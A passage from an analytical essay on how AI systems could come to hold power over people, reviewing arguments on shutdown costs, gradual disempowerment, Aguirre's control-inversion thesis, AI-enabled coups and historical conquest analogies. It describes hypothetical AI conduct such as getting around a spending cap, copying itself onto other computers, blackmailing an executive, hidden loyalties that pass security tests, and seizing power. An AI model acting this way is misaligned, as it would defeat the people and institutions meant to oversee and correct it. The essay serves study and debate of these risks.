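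Once people rely on a system, taking it away does harm. Sabien gives the example of a hospital that saves 100 lives a week without AI and 200 with it. Anyone who proposes removing the AI is proposing to let 100 more patients die each week, although saving 100 seemed acceptable before the hospital had AI. The harm is smaller if the hospital can go back to an earlier version of the AI. If last year's version would save 180 patients a week, switching to it would mean 20 more deaths. Withdrawing authority from one AI system is therefore easier than withdrawing it from AI altogether, unless the older version has the same fault.

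Sabien calls "We can just shut it down" a "fabricated option", something that is physically possible but that nobody should expect to happen. When Thomas Edison died in 1931, the US government briefly considered cutting off electricity across the country for two minutes as a tribute. Critics said this would cost tens of millions of dollars and endanger lives, and President Hoover instead led a voluntary dimming of lights for one minute. Sabien argues that switching off dangerous AI would be far harder, because it could take much longer and rival countries might have to act together on a warning that many people did not believe.

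Americans in 1931 had little to gain from a blackout, so their refusal is weak evidence about how people would behave in an emergency. In 2020, many governments closed large parts of their economies within weeks to slow the spread of Covid-19, but they could see people dying. Sabien expects experts to keep disagreeing about whether a given AI system is dangerous, and while they argue, switching off gets more expensive with each new version.

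### Why institutions have needed people

Sabien's argument ends with a system that turns against people. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could permanently lose power even if no AI system tried to take it and each one did what its users asked.

Kulveit and colleagues apply the word "alignment" to institutions as well as AI systems. In their sense, an economy or a state is aligned to the extent that it gives people what they want. People keep institutions aligned partly through deliberate choices, such as voting, striking or boycotting a company. But institutions also need people's work and cooperation, which gives those who run them a reason to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and willing. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this need matters more than the deliberate choices. It is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society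 without it.

Most people earn money by working and spend it on things they want. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US economic output, and workers' share of that output has stayed at around 60% for more than a century. Farmers and baristas don't have to care about a coffee drinker to supply her coffee. They supply it because she can pay, and she can usually pay because she does useful work. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved on to others. If AI can do nearly all mental work more cheaply, people may have no other work to move on to. Less money would then reach workers, and companies would have less reason to make what people want.

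Companies would speed up this change because those that kept people in charge of every decision would be slower than their rivals. Kulveit and colleagues add that just expecting automation can also speed it up. If students expected AI to take over radiology, for example, fewer would study it, and hospitals would then need AI because they could not find enough radiologists.

People might stay rich for a long time, living on investments or state payments, while having less and less say in what the economy produces. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, which is much worse, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people struggle to afford necessities, even though the economy looks wealthy.

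Culture, which here includes beliefs and values as well as art, has depended on people to pass it on. A set of beliefs that ruined the community holding it usually disappeared with that community. This did not prevent cruel ideologies, but it limited how much damage they could do and still survive. AI systems can produce, recommend and respond to cultural material, so an idea might eventually spread among them whether or not it was good for people. A small early example is Sydney, a volatile and sometimes hostile personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it online, and these posts became training data for later models. Even Llama 3.1, from a different company, easily fell into similar behaviour after a few lines of prompting.

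States have needed people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Governments that wanted productive workers and a motivated army had reason to educate their citizens and give them political rights. Even a dictator needs police officers, who can refuse orders. If most tax revenue came from AI companies and AI systems did most of the policing, a government could ignore its citizens much more easily. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to "rentier states", which get their income from oil or similar sources and depend less on their people.

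The comparison is useful, but it shows only a tendency. Norway found large oil fields in the late 1960s and remained a democracy, probably because it already had strong democratic institutions. Pensioners do little paid work, yet rich countries spend heavily on them, partly because they vote. So people can keep formal rights after they stop being economically useful. But Norway still needs Norwegian teachers and police, and pensioners live among workers who expect to grow old, so neither case shows what would happen in a state that needed almost no one's work.

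### How a loss of influence spreads

These institutions could keep each other in check. If AI took people's jobs, for instance, a democratic state could tax AI companies and share out the money. But Kulveit and colleagues argue that people can also use the connections between institutions for harm. The tobacco industry spent decades using its money to influence laws and public attitudes. AI companies could do the same, then use the favourable laws to grow further.

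Government efforts to protect people from the effects of AI can also weaken people's influence over the government. If the state supports everyone after AI has taken their jobs, nobody goes hungry, but people then depend on a state that no longer needs their taxes. Similarly, a government that protected its citizens from AI-driven manipulation would gain more control over what they read, which could make it harder for them to hold that government to account.

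Kulveit and colleagues regard limits on AI mostly as stopgaps. The more value a company must give up to comply with a limit, the more it gains by evading it. If only some countries adopt limits, the strongest economies may end up in countries where people have the least influence. Kulveit and colleagues propose research into better measurements and institutions, but say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing the gradual loss of human influence.

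### Whether organisations can withhold power

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) compare AI to electricity and the internet. They expect it to transform society, but gradually and with people in control. Like Grace, they distinguish a system's capability from its power, and they think talk of superintelligence confuses the two. Narayanan said on the podcast *Hard Fork* that power also depends on the environment in which people deploy a system, and "that environment is something that we control" (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger 2025).

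In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published that September, Narayanan and Kapoor add that many of the limits on an AI system lie outside it, so the system can't remove them by improving its own design. For example, a better model does not automatically get a bank's permission to move money.

Narayanan and Kapoor also expect people to have time to decide what to permit. They distinguish invention, innovation and diffusion, which Jotwell, a website that reviews legal scholarship, illustrates with law firms. Building a new language model is invention, turning it into a legal research tool is innovation, and getting many law firms to adopt it is diffusion. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that giving people access to a system is much quicker than getting them to reorganise their work around it. Air traffic control still uses mid-20th-century technology, despite the enormous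 cost of not modernising. Doctors who want to delegate a diagnosis have to consider malpractice claims, professional codes and medical device regulation.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that poorly controlled AI will make too many errors to be worth using in business. In the trading example, this would mean that the unsupervised firm would lose more than $97,600 a day through mistakes that reviewers could have caught. They also think people can control AI systems without first aligning them, and that doing so does not look especially hard.

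*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, objects that slow adoption reflects how institutions work and is weak evidence about AI. A law firm that takes fifteen years to reorganise might still eventually hand over nearly everything. The essay adds that a system that makes few errors could still be dangerous, since a single billion-dollar mistake might be enough.

The same essay disputes that intelligence and power are separate. The most powerful people are rarely the cleverest, but they can hire clever people, and an AI system could hire both people and other AI systems. The essay also argues that people have already given AI access to important decisions, citing its wide use in the US armed forces. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that a system can't hire anyone until somebody gives it money and permission to spend it. That reply is sound only as long as people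 keep refusing to do so.

An AI's persuasiveness could make it harder for people to refuse it power. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not be much better than trained people at persuading anyone to act against their own interests. *AI is Not Normal Technology* cites a 2025 experiment in which GPT-4, when it could personalise its arguments, was usually more persuasive than its human opponents in one-on-one debates. The experiment tests only part of the prediction, because winning a debate is different from getting a manager to hand over a password. But it suggests that organisations should not rely on individual employees to resist persuasion by AI.

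Another critic doubts that the "normal" future would leave people with much power to withhold from AI. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, interprets Narayanan as expecting AI to take over most decisions, even from Apple's Tim Cook. In Wladawsky-Berger's summary of the theory, people would spend a growing part of their jobs working with AI and controlling it. The two descriptions are compatible if people can still overrule the system and manage without it; otherwise, people whose job is to control AI would have little real control over it.

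Narayanan and Kapoor call their view "as much a prescription as a prediction". Sabien would object that organisations may not withhold power even if they can. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that liability law and professional codes already make organisations withhold it, without any agreement between rival countries. I find this convincing for medicine and aviation, where failures are visible and somebody is liable, but less so for a trading firm or an AI company's own research department, where outsiders see little of what the system does. Narayanan and Kapoor also acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong, especially if AI systems become able to improve themselves repeatedly.

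### Resistance and conflict

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) argues that scenarios such as gradual disempowerment portray people as passive. Kulveit and colleagues argue that each loss of influence makes further losses more likely. Jedlička thinks such losses would also provoke people to fight back. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and rioters attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, the Writers Guild of America has demanded rules on the use of AI in film and television. Workers who lose their jobs to AI are often highly skilled, which may make it easier for them to organise than it was for the Luddites.

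People may also act before the losses occur. A healthy bank can fail because its customers believe it will and withdraw their money. Jedlička suggests that the expectation of superintelligence could similarly cause an upheaval large enough to redirect or stop the development of AI. He calls this a "social singularity". Warnings such as Sabien's could then help prevent the predicted outcome.

Jedlička also doubts that people everywhere would lose power in the same way. The European Union has stricter AI laws and a long tradition of worker protection, the Chinese Communist Party tightly controls companies, and the United States relies more on voluntary measures. He expects AI to spread at different speeds and meet different kinds of opposition in these places. Kulveit and colleagues can answer that competition could put countries that hold back at a disadvantage, but the strength of this answer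 depends on how much power those countries would lose by moving more slowly.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest that a state with advanced AI surveillance and policing could stop unrest before it became a threat. Jedlička finds their discussion of revolt too brief, but he concedes some points in their favor. He grants that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived, that present-day protests are too small to halt AI, and that many people whose income depends on AI would defend it. He also grants that suppressing an uprising might strengthen the existing order.

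The history of strikes suggests that the timing of resistance matters a great deal. A strike works because the employer needs the strikers, so automation that gives workers a reason to strike can also make the strike useless. Resistance therefore has the best chance while companies and governments still depend on people. Jedlička's objection is strong for that period, and Kulveit and colleagues have no good reason to assume that people won't resist then. The objection is much weaker for a society in which AI already does most of the work and the policing. Conflict could even make that society arrive sooner, because a government that no longer trusted its police to confront a crowd would have another reason to replace them with machines.

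## Why the absorption of power is treated as the central danger

Bostrom's argument depends on the system trying to take power, and Sabien's depends on people gladly handing it over. In *Control Inversion*, Aguirre argues that people would lose power to a superintelligence even if it wanted to obey them and nobody had decided to give it authority. He gives three arguments, each against a different reason for thinking people could stay in control.

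Aguirre regards control as inherently adversarial, because a limit makes a difference only when the system would otherwise have crossed it. If a company caps an agent's spending at $1,000, the cap doesn't affect a plan that costs $500, but it blocks one that costs $5,000, and instrumental convergence then gives the agent a reason to get around it. Aguirre expects people to lose such contests against a system that is faster and better at strategy, whatever limits they start with.

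A corrigible system would accept a cap even if it could evade it. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) points out that getting a system to value such limits is the alignment problem again. It adds that a capable system might decide for itself to accept correction, because governing well among many other agents requires people's trust. But people could not rely on this for long, since the system might reason differently once it no longer needed their trust.

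Aguirre thinks that even if the system had no wish to resist, the gap in speed, complexity and depth of thought would make control impossible or meaningless. In *AI: Autonomous or controllable? Pick one*, a 2025 Clearer Thinking podcast episode, he imagines running a thousand times faster than the person in charge of him, who has told him to invent a fusion reactor. He wonders whether it should produce 10 gigawatts or 100. An answer that takes an hour would feel to him like a six-week wait, so he would probably just choose. Elsewhere, Aguirre imagines a new AI system whose creator is a potted fern. The system is devoted to the fern, which can answer one question a week and has perhaps left some detailed notes.

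His remaining argument is that even if developers knew how to control a superintelligence, competition and the economic pressure to delegate would favour systems that needed less supervision. If a system could copy itself onto other computers, any lapse would also be hard to reverse. So anyone who expects people to stay in control has to expect a system that doesn't resist, a way of supervising it despite the gap, and developers who are willing to supervise it despite these pressures.

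Aguirre leaves open a technical route in which developers use formal verification, which means proving mathematically that software meets its specification, and extend a system's abilities gradually and very carefully. He thinks this would require a near-complete reversal of current priorities. He also expects the step from human-level AI to superintelligence to be much faster than most people assume, which would leave little time for that reversal.

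### The slow chief executive

Aguirre illustrates the gap with a chief executive who experiences time at one fiftieth of the rate of her fast-growing company. When she sleeps for eight hours, 400 hours pass for the company, enough for each employee to do ten 40-hour weeks of work. A half-hour meeting with her takes 25 hours of the company's time, and a ten-minute wait for her signature takes more than eight.

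She also sees very little of what happens. Suppose the company has 100 managers who each make one important decision per working day, and she needs ten minutes to review a decision. During her own eight-hour day, the company gets through 50 working days and 5,000 important decisions. She can review 48 of them, or about 1%. If the company doubles in size, the share she can review falls to about 0.5%. She could ask to see only the 48 that matter most, but somebody at the company would have to pick them, and that person would have a lot of influence over her decisions.

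Clark, who finds the analogy quite persuasive, stresses that the employees mean well. They find bureaucratic ways around the chief executive because they want the company to run in real time. For example, a supplier might need an answer by Friday, so the staff adopt a rule that two days of silence from her, about an hour of her time, counts as approval. They might start to treat remarks she made months ago as standing policy, and combine 200 decisions into one report with one recommendation. They might then appoint a deputy who works at their speed and decides well, so hardly anyone wants to go back to waiting. By the time she objects to a project, customers might have relied on it for a year, although only a week has passed for her.

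Nobody at this company has rebelled, and she has never signed away her authority. Most employees would sincerely say that she is in charge. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* describes a similar drift in government, in which a more capable tier gradually displaces a less capable one because it visibly performs better on more and more problems.

The example also shows that the five abilities Aguirre requires for meaningful control would not all disappear at once. She would probably lose the ability to override decisions first, because she can override one only if she is awake before it takes effect. She would soon lose understanding too, since a one-hour briefing has to cover hundreds of hours of work. She could still change the company's goals, but only in broad terms, and the employees would work out the details while she slept. Limits on behaviour would last longer because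 employees can follow a rule when she isn't there, though a rule written for last year's business may not cover new dangers. She might never lose the ability to shut the company down, but it would help only if she heard about an emergency in time and was willing to lose the company.

Owners already control organisations that act faster than they do. Shareholders may vote only once a year, yet they can replace a board. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise argues that effective control doesn't require a person to approve every action. People need enough information to recognise a problem, enough time to respond, and a workable way to stop the activity. Limited permissions, automated monitoring and tested emergency procedures can reduce how much they have to supervise themselves.

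But shareholders rely on auditors, courts and journalists who think about as fast as the managers they watch. Only other AI systems could watch a superintelligence at its own speed, and people would then have to control those systems too. The analogy is a strong argument against relying on personal supervision, but a weaker one against institutions built to supervise a superintelligence, provided that people can trust the AI systems working in them.

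### Whether racing to superintelligence defeats itself

If a superintelligence would absorb its builders' power, the first country to build one would gain no lasting advantage. Aguirre concludes that the race is self-defeating, because winning it would only determine who introduces an uncontrollable power into the world.

It doesn't follow that each country would do best to stop. Suppose, for illustration, that a country values controlling a superintelligence at 100, living under a rival's controlled superintelligence at −50, and an uncontrolled superintelligence at −100. If nobody builds one, the value is 0. The builder has a 40% chance of keeping control, and if both countries build, each is equally likely to finish first. The average results for the country are:

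| | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Country holds back | 0 | −80 |
| Country builds | −20 | −50 |

The country should hold back if its rival does, but if the rival builds, the country does better by building too, because −50 is better than −80. Both would prefer that nobody built a superintelligence, but each must trust the other to hold back. Racing may also leave less time for safety work. If the country's entry cut the chance of control from 40% to below 16%, it should stay out even if its rival builds.

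Aguirre's claim is therefore a better reason for countries to make an agreement than for one country to stop alone. Racing a rival would still be a mistake if it made control much less likely, and pointless if nobody could keep control anyway. Aguirre nearly believes that nobody could, since he thinks the first builder would not control its system for long, if at all.

### Why losing power could be worse than a system with bad goals

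An AI system with bad goals but little power does limited harm, and people can correct it. Suppose a hospital's booking system learns to favour patients who complain loudly. Quieter patients wait longer, a nurse notices, and the hospital changes the software. If the same system ran every hospital in the country and nobody could change it, this small fault would harm patients for as long as the system lasted.

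Losing power is dangerous mainly because people can then no longer correct other mistakes, including undiscovered mistakes in a system's goals. *Precedents for the Unprecedented* therefore identifies the primary risk of superintelligence as building a system that is better than people at holding power. It predicts that the stronger party will lock in arrangements that the weaker party can't undo.

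A superintelligence's having good goals would still make a great difference. Aguirre told Clearer Thinking that parents usually try hard to keep their children safe, even though the children don't control them. He expects control over a superintelligence to fail, so he thinks humanity would probably need alignment to survive. *What Would Power-Seeking Misaligned AGI Actually Do?* draws on evolutionary biology and game theory to examine the common premise that such an artificial general intelligence (AGI) would use its power against human welfare. If that premise is false, people could lose a great deal of power without a catastrophe.

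The argument for putting power first is that people may be wrong about a system's goals, and can correct the mistake only if they still have some power. They may also disagree about which goals are good. Aguirre notes that mathematicians have proved that no method of combining several people's preferences can meet certain requirements they would all endorse. A system could be perfectly aligned with one group and leave everyone else with no way to object.

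### When AI gains power and people lose none

AI could gain a great deal of power without people losing anything. Bales distinguishes three ways in which people could lose, which *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) summarises as domination, incapacitation and disenfranchisement.

AI systems dominate people when they actively and illegitimately exercise power over them. An AI air traffic controller does not dominate pilots by telling them when to land, but it would dominate politicians if it grounded their planes because they wanted to replace it.

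Incapacitation means that AI systems undermine people's ability to get what they want, as when AI-run businesses outbid households for energy. This can happen without any AI system giving anyone orders. It often depends on scarcity, since households would lose nothing if suppliers built enough power stations for everyone.

In disenfranchisement, AI systems play the key role in determining humanity's future. The slow chief executive is in a similar position within her company. As it grows, she gets richer and no employee gives her orders, but she no longer decides where the company is going. Aguirre's argument is strongest for this kind of loss, which is also the easiest to overlook because people can be better off in most other ways while it happens.

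### Losing control without any AI gaining it

Chin and colleagues argue that people can lose control without any AI system gaining it, and that systems far below superintelligence can cause this. The word "absorb", by contrast, suggests that an AI system gains whatever power people lose.

They define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals that are not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. Influence over the world is not enough, since a farmer with a great harvest still goes hungry if he can't cook. A person or group in control must be able to set goals and change them later. Control also requires a working control loop, which is the ability to sense what is happening, decide what to do and intervene. It requires what cyberneticians, who study control in machines and living things, call "requisite variety", or enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the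 way. Finally, the parts of the controller's organisation must have goals that fit together well enough.

AI can disrupt any of these. Imagine that thousands of faulty home assistants start calling a city's emergency line. The dispatchers can't tell which calls are real, so they send ambulances to the wrong addresses. The city has lost control of its ambulance service because it can no longer sense where the emergencies are, even though the assistants have gained no money, authority or power over anyone.

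Chin and colleagues also disagree with Aguirre about what people have to control. His five requirements concern the AI system, while Chin and colleagues care more about whether people can get the things they value, which they think might be possible without direct control over AI. By their definition, the slow chief executive could lose control of the company's daily business but still control its overall direction, if the company reliably did what she wanted and followed her when she changed her mind.

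Their definition is very broad. They accept that losing control in this sense has long been possible, so an example of it tells us little about the risk of catastrophe. The city could disconnect the assistants and restore its emergency line by the evening. Still, the example shows that people can't protect themselves just by withholding authority from AI systems.

### Who gains power if AI stays controllable

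Aguirre may be wrong that people will lose control. Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose argued in *AI Is Easy to Control* (2023) that each generation of controllable AI systems can help people control the next, even at very high levels of capability. If they are right, people could also trust AI systems to monitor a superintelligence.

*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) gives other reasons for hope. A new superintelligence would start with the knowledge of its time and would have to wait for physical experiments, so its competence would grow over months or years. According to the paper, the immediate danger is control over critical infrastructure, which people can restrict however intelligent a system becomes. A system that persuaded someone to give it control would still face institutional and technical chokepoints, such as mandatory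 delays before an authorisation takes effect. The paper concedes that these measures could not stop a system that bypassed them and acted before anyone responded.

Even an easy and reliable method of control would not be enough to rule out AI takeover, because people would still have to use it. *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* argues that takeover would remain a concern even if control had an easy technical solution, partly because of competition.

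If control works, power goes to whoever controls the AI. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that a very small group, or even one person, could seize power in an established democracy. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials, who might refuse to help, with advanced AI systems loyal only to him. The head of an AI project could build a secret loyalty into AI systems, so that military robots pass every security test and later join a coup. A few senior people could also keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them for weapons development, strategy, persuasion and hacking until the group was strong enough to take over.

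Several of the abilities that Aguirre requires for control would be useful to coup plotters, because a leader who can rewrite a system's goals and override its decisions can make it help him. Davidson and colleagues therefore want AI projects to enforce rules against such misuse, check their systems for secret loyalties, and share access to the most capable ones. Forethought, the research organisation that published the paper on coups, also published *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, which suggests spreading data centres and chip supply chains across democratic countries.

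If an AI system would refuse to help with a coup, its owner doesn't fully control it. Greater human control is therefore safer only if no single person has all of it. Requiring several independent people to approve any change to a system's goals would let humanity correct the system without letting one person use it against everyone else.

Aguirre would probably expect a dictator who relied on a superintelligence to lose power to it soon. But a coup may not require a superintelligence. Davidson and colleagues worry about systems that surpass human experts at the skills needed to seize power, and people may be able to control those systems. A small group could use them to take over a country and later lose it to more capable ones.

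### Whether a human or an AI takeover would be worse

In another essay from 2025, *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, Davidson argues that an AI system might make a better ruler than the kind of person who would seize power. Current models are more patient, honest and selfless than most people. Human evolution often rewarded selfishness and cruelty, whereas developers can try to train them out of a system. Someone who stages a coup is also likely to be more ruthless than average.

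This comparison is less favourable to AI once a takeover has happened. If a system seized power against its developers' wishes, its training would have failed, so the good behaviour of ordinary models would be weak evidence of how it would behave. Even a cruel human ruler would probably want other people around and might care about his children or his reputation, whereas a system with alien goals might have no use for people. Human rulers also die, though an AI system could go on enforcing a dead ruler's wishes.

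Human extinction therefore seems more likely after an AI takeover, while deliberate cruelty may be more likely under a human dictator. Which takeover is worse overall depends on how one compares those outcomes and on what goals a failed training process would produce. The answer affects policy because, if a human takeover would be nearly as bad, a measure that makes AI takeover less likely by giving one person complete control may do little good.

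### Mass harm without authority

People could also cause mass harm with an AI that has no authority. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, warn that capable AI hackers and virologists would make it easier for rogue actors to cause a catastrophe. A system that only answers questions about viruses has no bank account and can't give anyone orders, but a terrorist could use its answers.

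Hackers have already used AI in a similar way. The Future of Life Institute cites a 2025 Anthropic report on Chinese hackers who got Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to carry out an attack on technology companies and government agencies that was 80 to 90% automated. The agent was working for the hackers, so the attack increased their power rather than its own.

Absorption is not the only way AI could contribute to a catastrophe, and in the near term misuse may well kill more people. The case for calling absorption central is stronger when the concern is permanent loss, because the survivors of most attacks, even terrible ones, can still change the law, close a laboratory or withdraw the AI system that helped. An engineered pandemic that killed nearly everyone would be an exception, since it would leave hardly anybody to correct the mistake even if no AI system had held any power.

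## Historical analogies of conquest, chartered companies and emergency powers

Nobody has seen a superintelligence gain power, so people debating how it might happen often look to history. They cite conquerors who defeated much larger societies, a trading company that came to govern about 20 million people, and politicians who became dictators partly through votes. In all these cases, power was partly seized and partly given. The conquerors needed a lot of local help, and the people who granted power had often just lost a battle or were surrounded by armed men.

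### Three small forces

In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020), Daniel Kokotajlo uses the examples of three Iberian commanders to argue that an AI system could take over the world without overwhelming strength. He was responding to a view he had heard from Grace and others, that taking over the world requires being stronger than everyone else combined. He published the essay through AI Impacts, Grace's research project, and later co-wrote the scenario AI 2027. He admits he is not a historian.

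| Commander | European troops | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Hernán Cortés | About 500 when he landed in 1519, about 1,000 at the final assault in 1521 | The Aztec Empire, with several million people |
| Francisco Pizarro | 168 in 1532 | The Inca Empire, which was much bigger |
| Afonso de Albuquerque | Usually about 1,000, between 1506 and 1513 | The main ports of the Indian Ocean |

Kokotajlo concludes from these cases that a small force can occasionally conquer a large part of the world quickly, even if it has a tiny share of the world's resources and its technology and cunning are only somewhat better than its opponents'. It may also know very little about the place it invades, as Cortés did, and it may be disunited. Cortés had to defeat a Spanish force twice the size of his own that came to arrest him, and Pizarro's men fought a civil war against each other.

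If the same holds for AI, a takeover would not require exotic inventions such as self-replicating nanobots. Kokotajlo thinks it might be enough to have better software for tasks such as piloting drones, breaking into networks and producing propaganda. A system that escaped from its training knowing only a few facts about its makers could learn the rest afterwards. Several AI systems might even defeat humanity while competing with each other.

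Kokotajlo doubts that technology alone explains the conquests. He doubts that 500 local warriors, who knew the country far better than the Spanish did, would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them his equipment, trained them well and gone home. He guesses that the Europeans had more experience, since the Spanish had already conquered the Canary Islands and Pizarro could learn from Cortés. No AI system would have practice at taking over the world, but he suggests that greater intelligence might substitute for experience.

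Experience could also help the defenders. The Incas had apparently heard nothing about the fall of the Aztecs a decade earlier, so their emperor agreed to meet Pizarro and was ambushed. Defenders would have the benefit of experience against an AI only if its first takeover attempt failed, but news of that attempt would spread worldwide within hours, and people would be much harder to surprise a second time.

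### What historians make of the story

Kokotajlo's figures are mostly sound. World History Encyclopedia also puts Pizarro's force at 168 men. According to *The three greatest myths of the Fall of Tenochtitlán*, an Oxford University Press article, about 1,000 Spaniards were present when the siege of the Aztec capital ended, and less than 1% of the attackers were Spanish. The last two figures imply an army of more than 100,000, which fits Kokotajlo's estimate of 80,000 to 200,000 local allies.

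He seems to exaggerate when he says Cortés landed with about a thousandth as many troops as Tenochtitlan had. By his own estimate, the Aztecs had 80,000 to 300,000 warriors at the final assault, so Cortés's 500 men would have been between 1/160 and 1/600 of that number. Smallpox had killed many people by then, so the ratio when he landed may have been closer to a thousandth.

The claim that the conquest was quick is harder to defend. Kokotajlo writes that Cortés ruled Mexico two years after invading it. The Oxford article treats the fall of the capital in August 1521 as the beginning of the Spanish conquest, not its end. Two other city-states, Tetzcoco and Tlaxcala, were then ready to dominate the region, and Spanish campaigns in and around the former empire went on for another 26 years. The American Historical Association says the Spaniards took the rest of the century to conquer what is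 now Mexico.

When a commenter raised a similar objection, Kokotajlo replied that the important date for AI is when people lose any realistic chance to resist, which may come long before the conqueror controls everything. That is fair, but it makes the conquest of Mexico hard to date, because in 1521 a thousand Spaniards could probably not have defeated Tetzcoco and Tlaxcala together.

Afonso's victories were more limited. Macmillan's *A Portuguese Empire of Commerce*, a textbook chapter, says the Portuguese had a real advantage in naval warfare but took most of their bases from small and weak states. According to the London Review Bookshop's summary of *Empires of the Weak*, the political scientist J. C. Sharman argues that Europeans had no general military superiority at the time and deferred to strong Asian states. He says they came to dominate the sea largely because those states cared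 little about it.

Afonso's career shows how a small force can control trade without governing the people who depend on it. An AI system might do something similar by controlling a payment network. But a modern government would find the loss of its banks much harder to ignore than the great land empires found foreign control of the sea.

### Allies and captive emperors

If fewer than one in a hundred of the attackers at Tenochtitlan were Spanish, Mesoamerican allies did most of the fighting. The archaeologist David Carballo writes in *Native conquistadors* (Oxford University Press, 2021) that the Spanish invasion would have been impossible without such allies. The most important were the people of Tlaxcala, who had resisted the Aztecs for decades. They supplied tens of thousands of experienced warriors, along with food, local knowledge and a safe place to retreat.

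Tlaxcala's rulers twice chose to ally with Cortés. Their army fought the Spaniards at first. According to the historian Ross Hassig, the rulers then ordered their general, Xicotencatl, to stop, repeated the order four times, and finally told the army not to obey him. In June 1520, Cortés lost two thirds of his men while fleeing Tenochtitlan and went to Tlaxcala to recover. Xicotencatl urged the rulers not to renew the alliance, but they overruled him.

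At that point, the surviving Spaniards depended on Tlaxcala for food and shelter, and its rulers could probably have ended the invasion by turning on them. The rulers knowingly gave Cortés support that they could still withdraw, so this was a grant of power.

It is less clear whether Spain's allies knew what they were granting. Carballo explains that a victorious Mesoamerican state usually demanded taxes and obedience but left its subjects' politics, religion and economy alone. The allies expected similar terms, but Spain was building an empire that it ruled directly. Tlaxcala did negotiate some self-government for the rest of the sixteenth century. People who grant authority to an AI system also have to guess how it would behave once they could no longer stop it.

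Kokotajlo adds that Cortés took the emperor Moctezuma hostage and ruled the capital through him. Several historians reject or qualify this story. In *The Murder of Moctezuma* (2020), Matthew Restall argues that the Spaniards did not put the emperor in chains until May 1520 or later, about half a year after they arrived, and that he never surrendered. Restall thinks the conquistadors invented the surrender to justify the invasion. Jorge Cañizares-Esguerra, reviewing Restall's book *When Montezuma Met Cortés*, accepts the argument. He describes 250 battered Spaniards living beside the palace zoo as curiosities in Moctezuma's collection. *Surrender, coexistence and death in Tenochtitlán* reviews the Spanish and indigenous sources and finds that they describe an agreed pact rather than a typical arrest.

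The evidence from Peru is much better. Pizarro captured the emperor Atahualpa at their first meeting and accepted his offer of a ransom in gold and silver. During the eight months it took to collect the ransom, Atahualpa "continued to run his empire from captivity", according to World History Encyclopedia, while Pizarro waited for reinforcements. Pizarro then had him strangled.

Pizarro seized the Inca emperor Atahualpa, but the power this brought him depended on Inca officials' existing obedience to Atahualpa. He was using an authority that nobody would have granted him. An AI system could do the same by taking over a chief executive's email account or blackmailing her, since her staff would carry out the orders as if they were her own. A rule that employees must confirm unusual orders in person would protect the company against a stolen account, but not against blackmail.

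Borrowed authority can also fail. After killing Atahualpa, the Spaniards ruled through another emperor, Manco Inca. He escaped and led a rebellion that wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements but failed to retake the capital.

Kokotajlo includes this mixture of force and obedience in his own picture of the future. He suggests imagining a war in which people with AI advisers defeat people without them, and the advisers "somehow" end up as the real rulers. The Spanish case only partly explains that "somehow", the step in which power passes from people to AI. Spain could keep sending soldiers and settlers for decades after its allies had done most of the fighting, so the balance of power slowly shifted toward Spain. AI advisers could add to their numbers much faster if somebody gave them the computers to run on or they could take them.

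### Disease and civil war

Matthew Barnett, one of the critics Kokotajlo credits, objected that European diseases were the main reason the conquerors succeeded. Smallpox reached the Incas before Pizarro did. It killed their emperor and his heir, and two surviving sons then fought a civil war, which one of them, Atahualpa, had just won when the Spaniards arrived. Barnett also pointed out that Europeans could not conquer most of Africa until the late 19th century, because they lacked immunity to the diseases there. If he is right, the main lesson of the conquests for AI concerns pandemics and has little to do with cunning.

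Kokotajlo first qualified his conclusion with "in times of chaos & disruption, at least", but withdrew the caveat after reading three history books. He notes that neither plague nor civil war contributed to Afonso's success. Smallpox reached central Mexico only after Cortés had entered the capital and allied with Tlaxcala, and it killed his allies too.

He also argues that the numbers remain astonishing even after allowing for disease. If a force conquers a region that had 10,000 times as many people before an epidemic killed 90% of them, it has still conquered 1,000 times its own number. Barnett answered that a society that has lost nine tenths of its people, including many of its leaders, does not work like a healthy society a tenth the size, because its chain of command may have collapsed.

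Disease can't explain why Tlaxcala joined Cortés in 1519. But Tenochtitlan's defenders were starving and sick with smallpox in 1521, and in Peru an epidemic helped cause the civil war that Pizarro exploited. Of the three men, only Afonso succeeded without an epidemic, and he did not conquer an empire.

This weakens Kokotajlo's argument about cunning, but it does not make the comparison reassuring. The conquistadors were lucky that the diseases they carried killed far more of their enemies than of their own men. An AI system can't catch a disease, so a pandemic would directly harm only its opponents.

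### The East India Company

On 31 December 1600, Queen Elizabeth I chartered the East India Company to trade in the Indian Ocean region. The political scientist Allison Stanger retells its history in a 2025 essay for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, which (Roughly) Daily's *I believe there are more instances of the abridgement of freedom* quotes at length. She says the charter allowed the Company only to set up trading posts, negotiate with local rulers and defend its commercial interests. By 1677 it could mint coins for the English Crown. By 1765 it controlled tax collection in the Indian provinces of Bengal, Bihar and Orissa, where roughly 20 million people lived.

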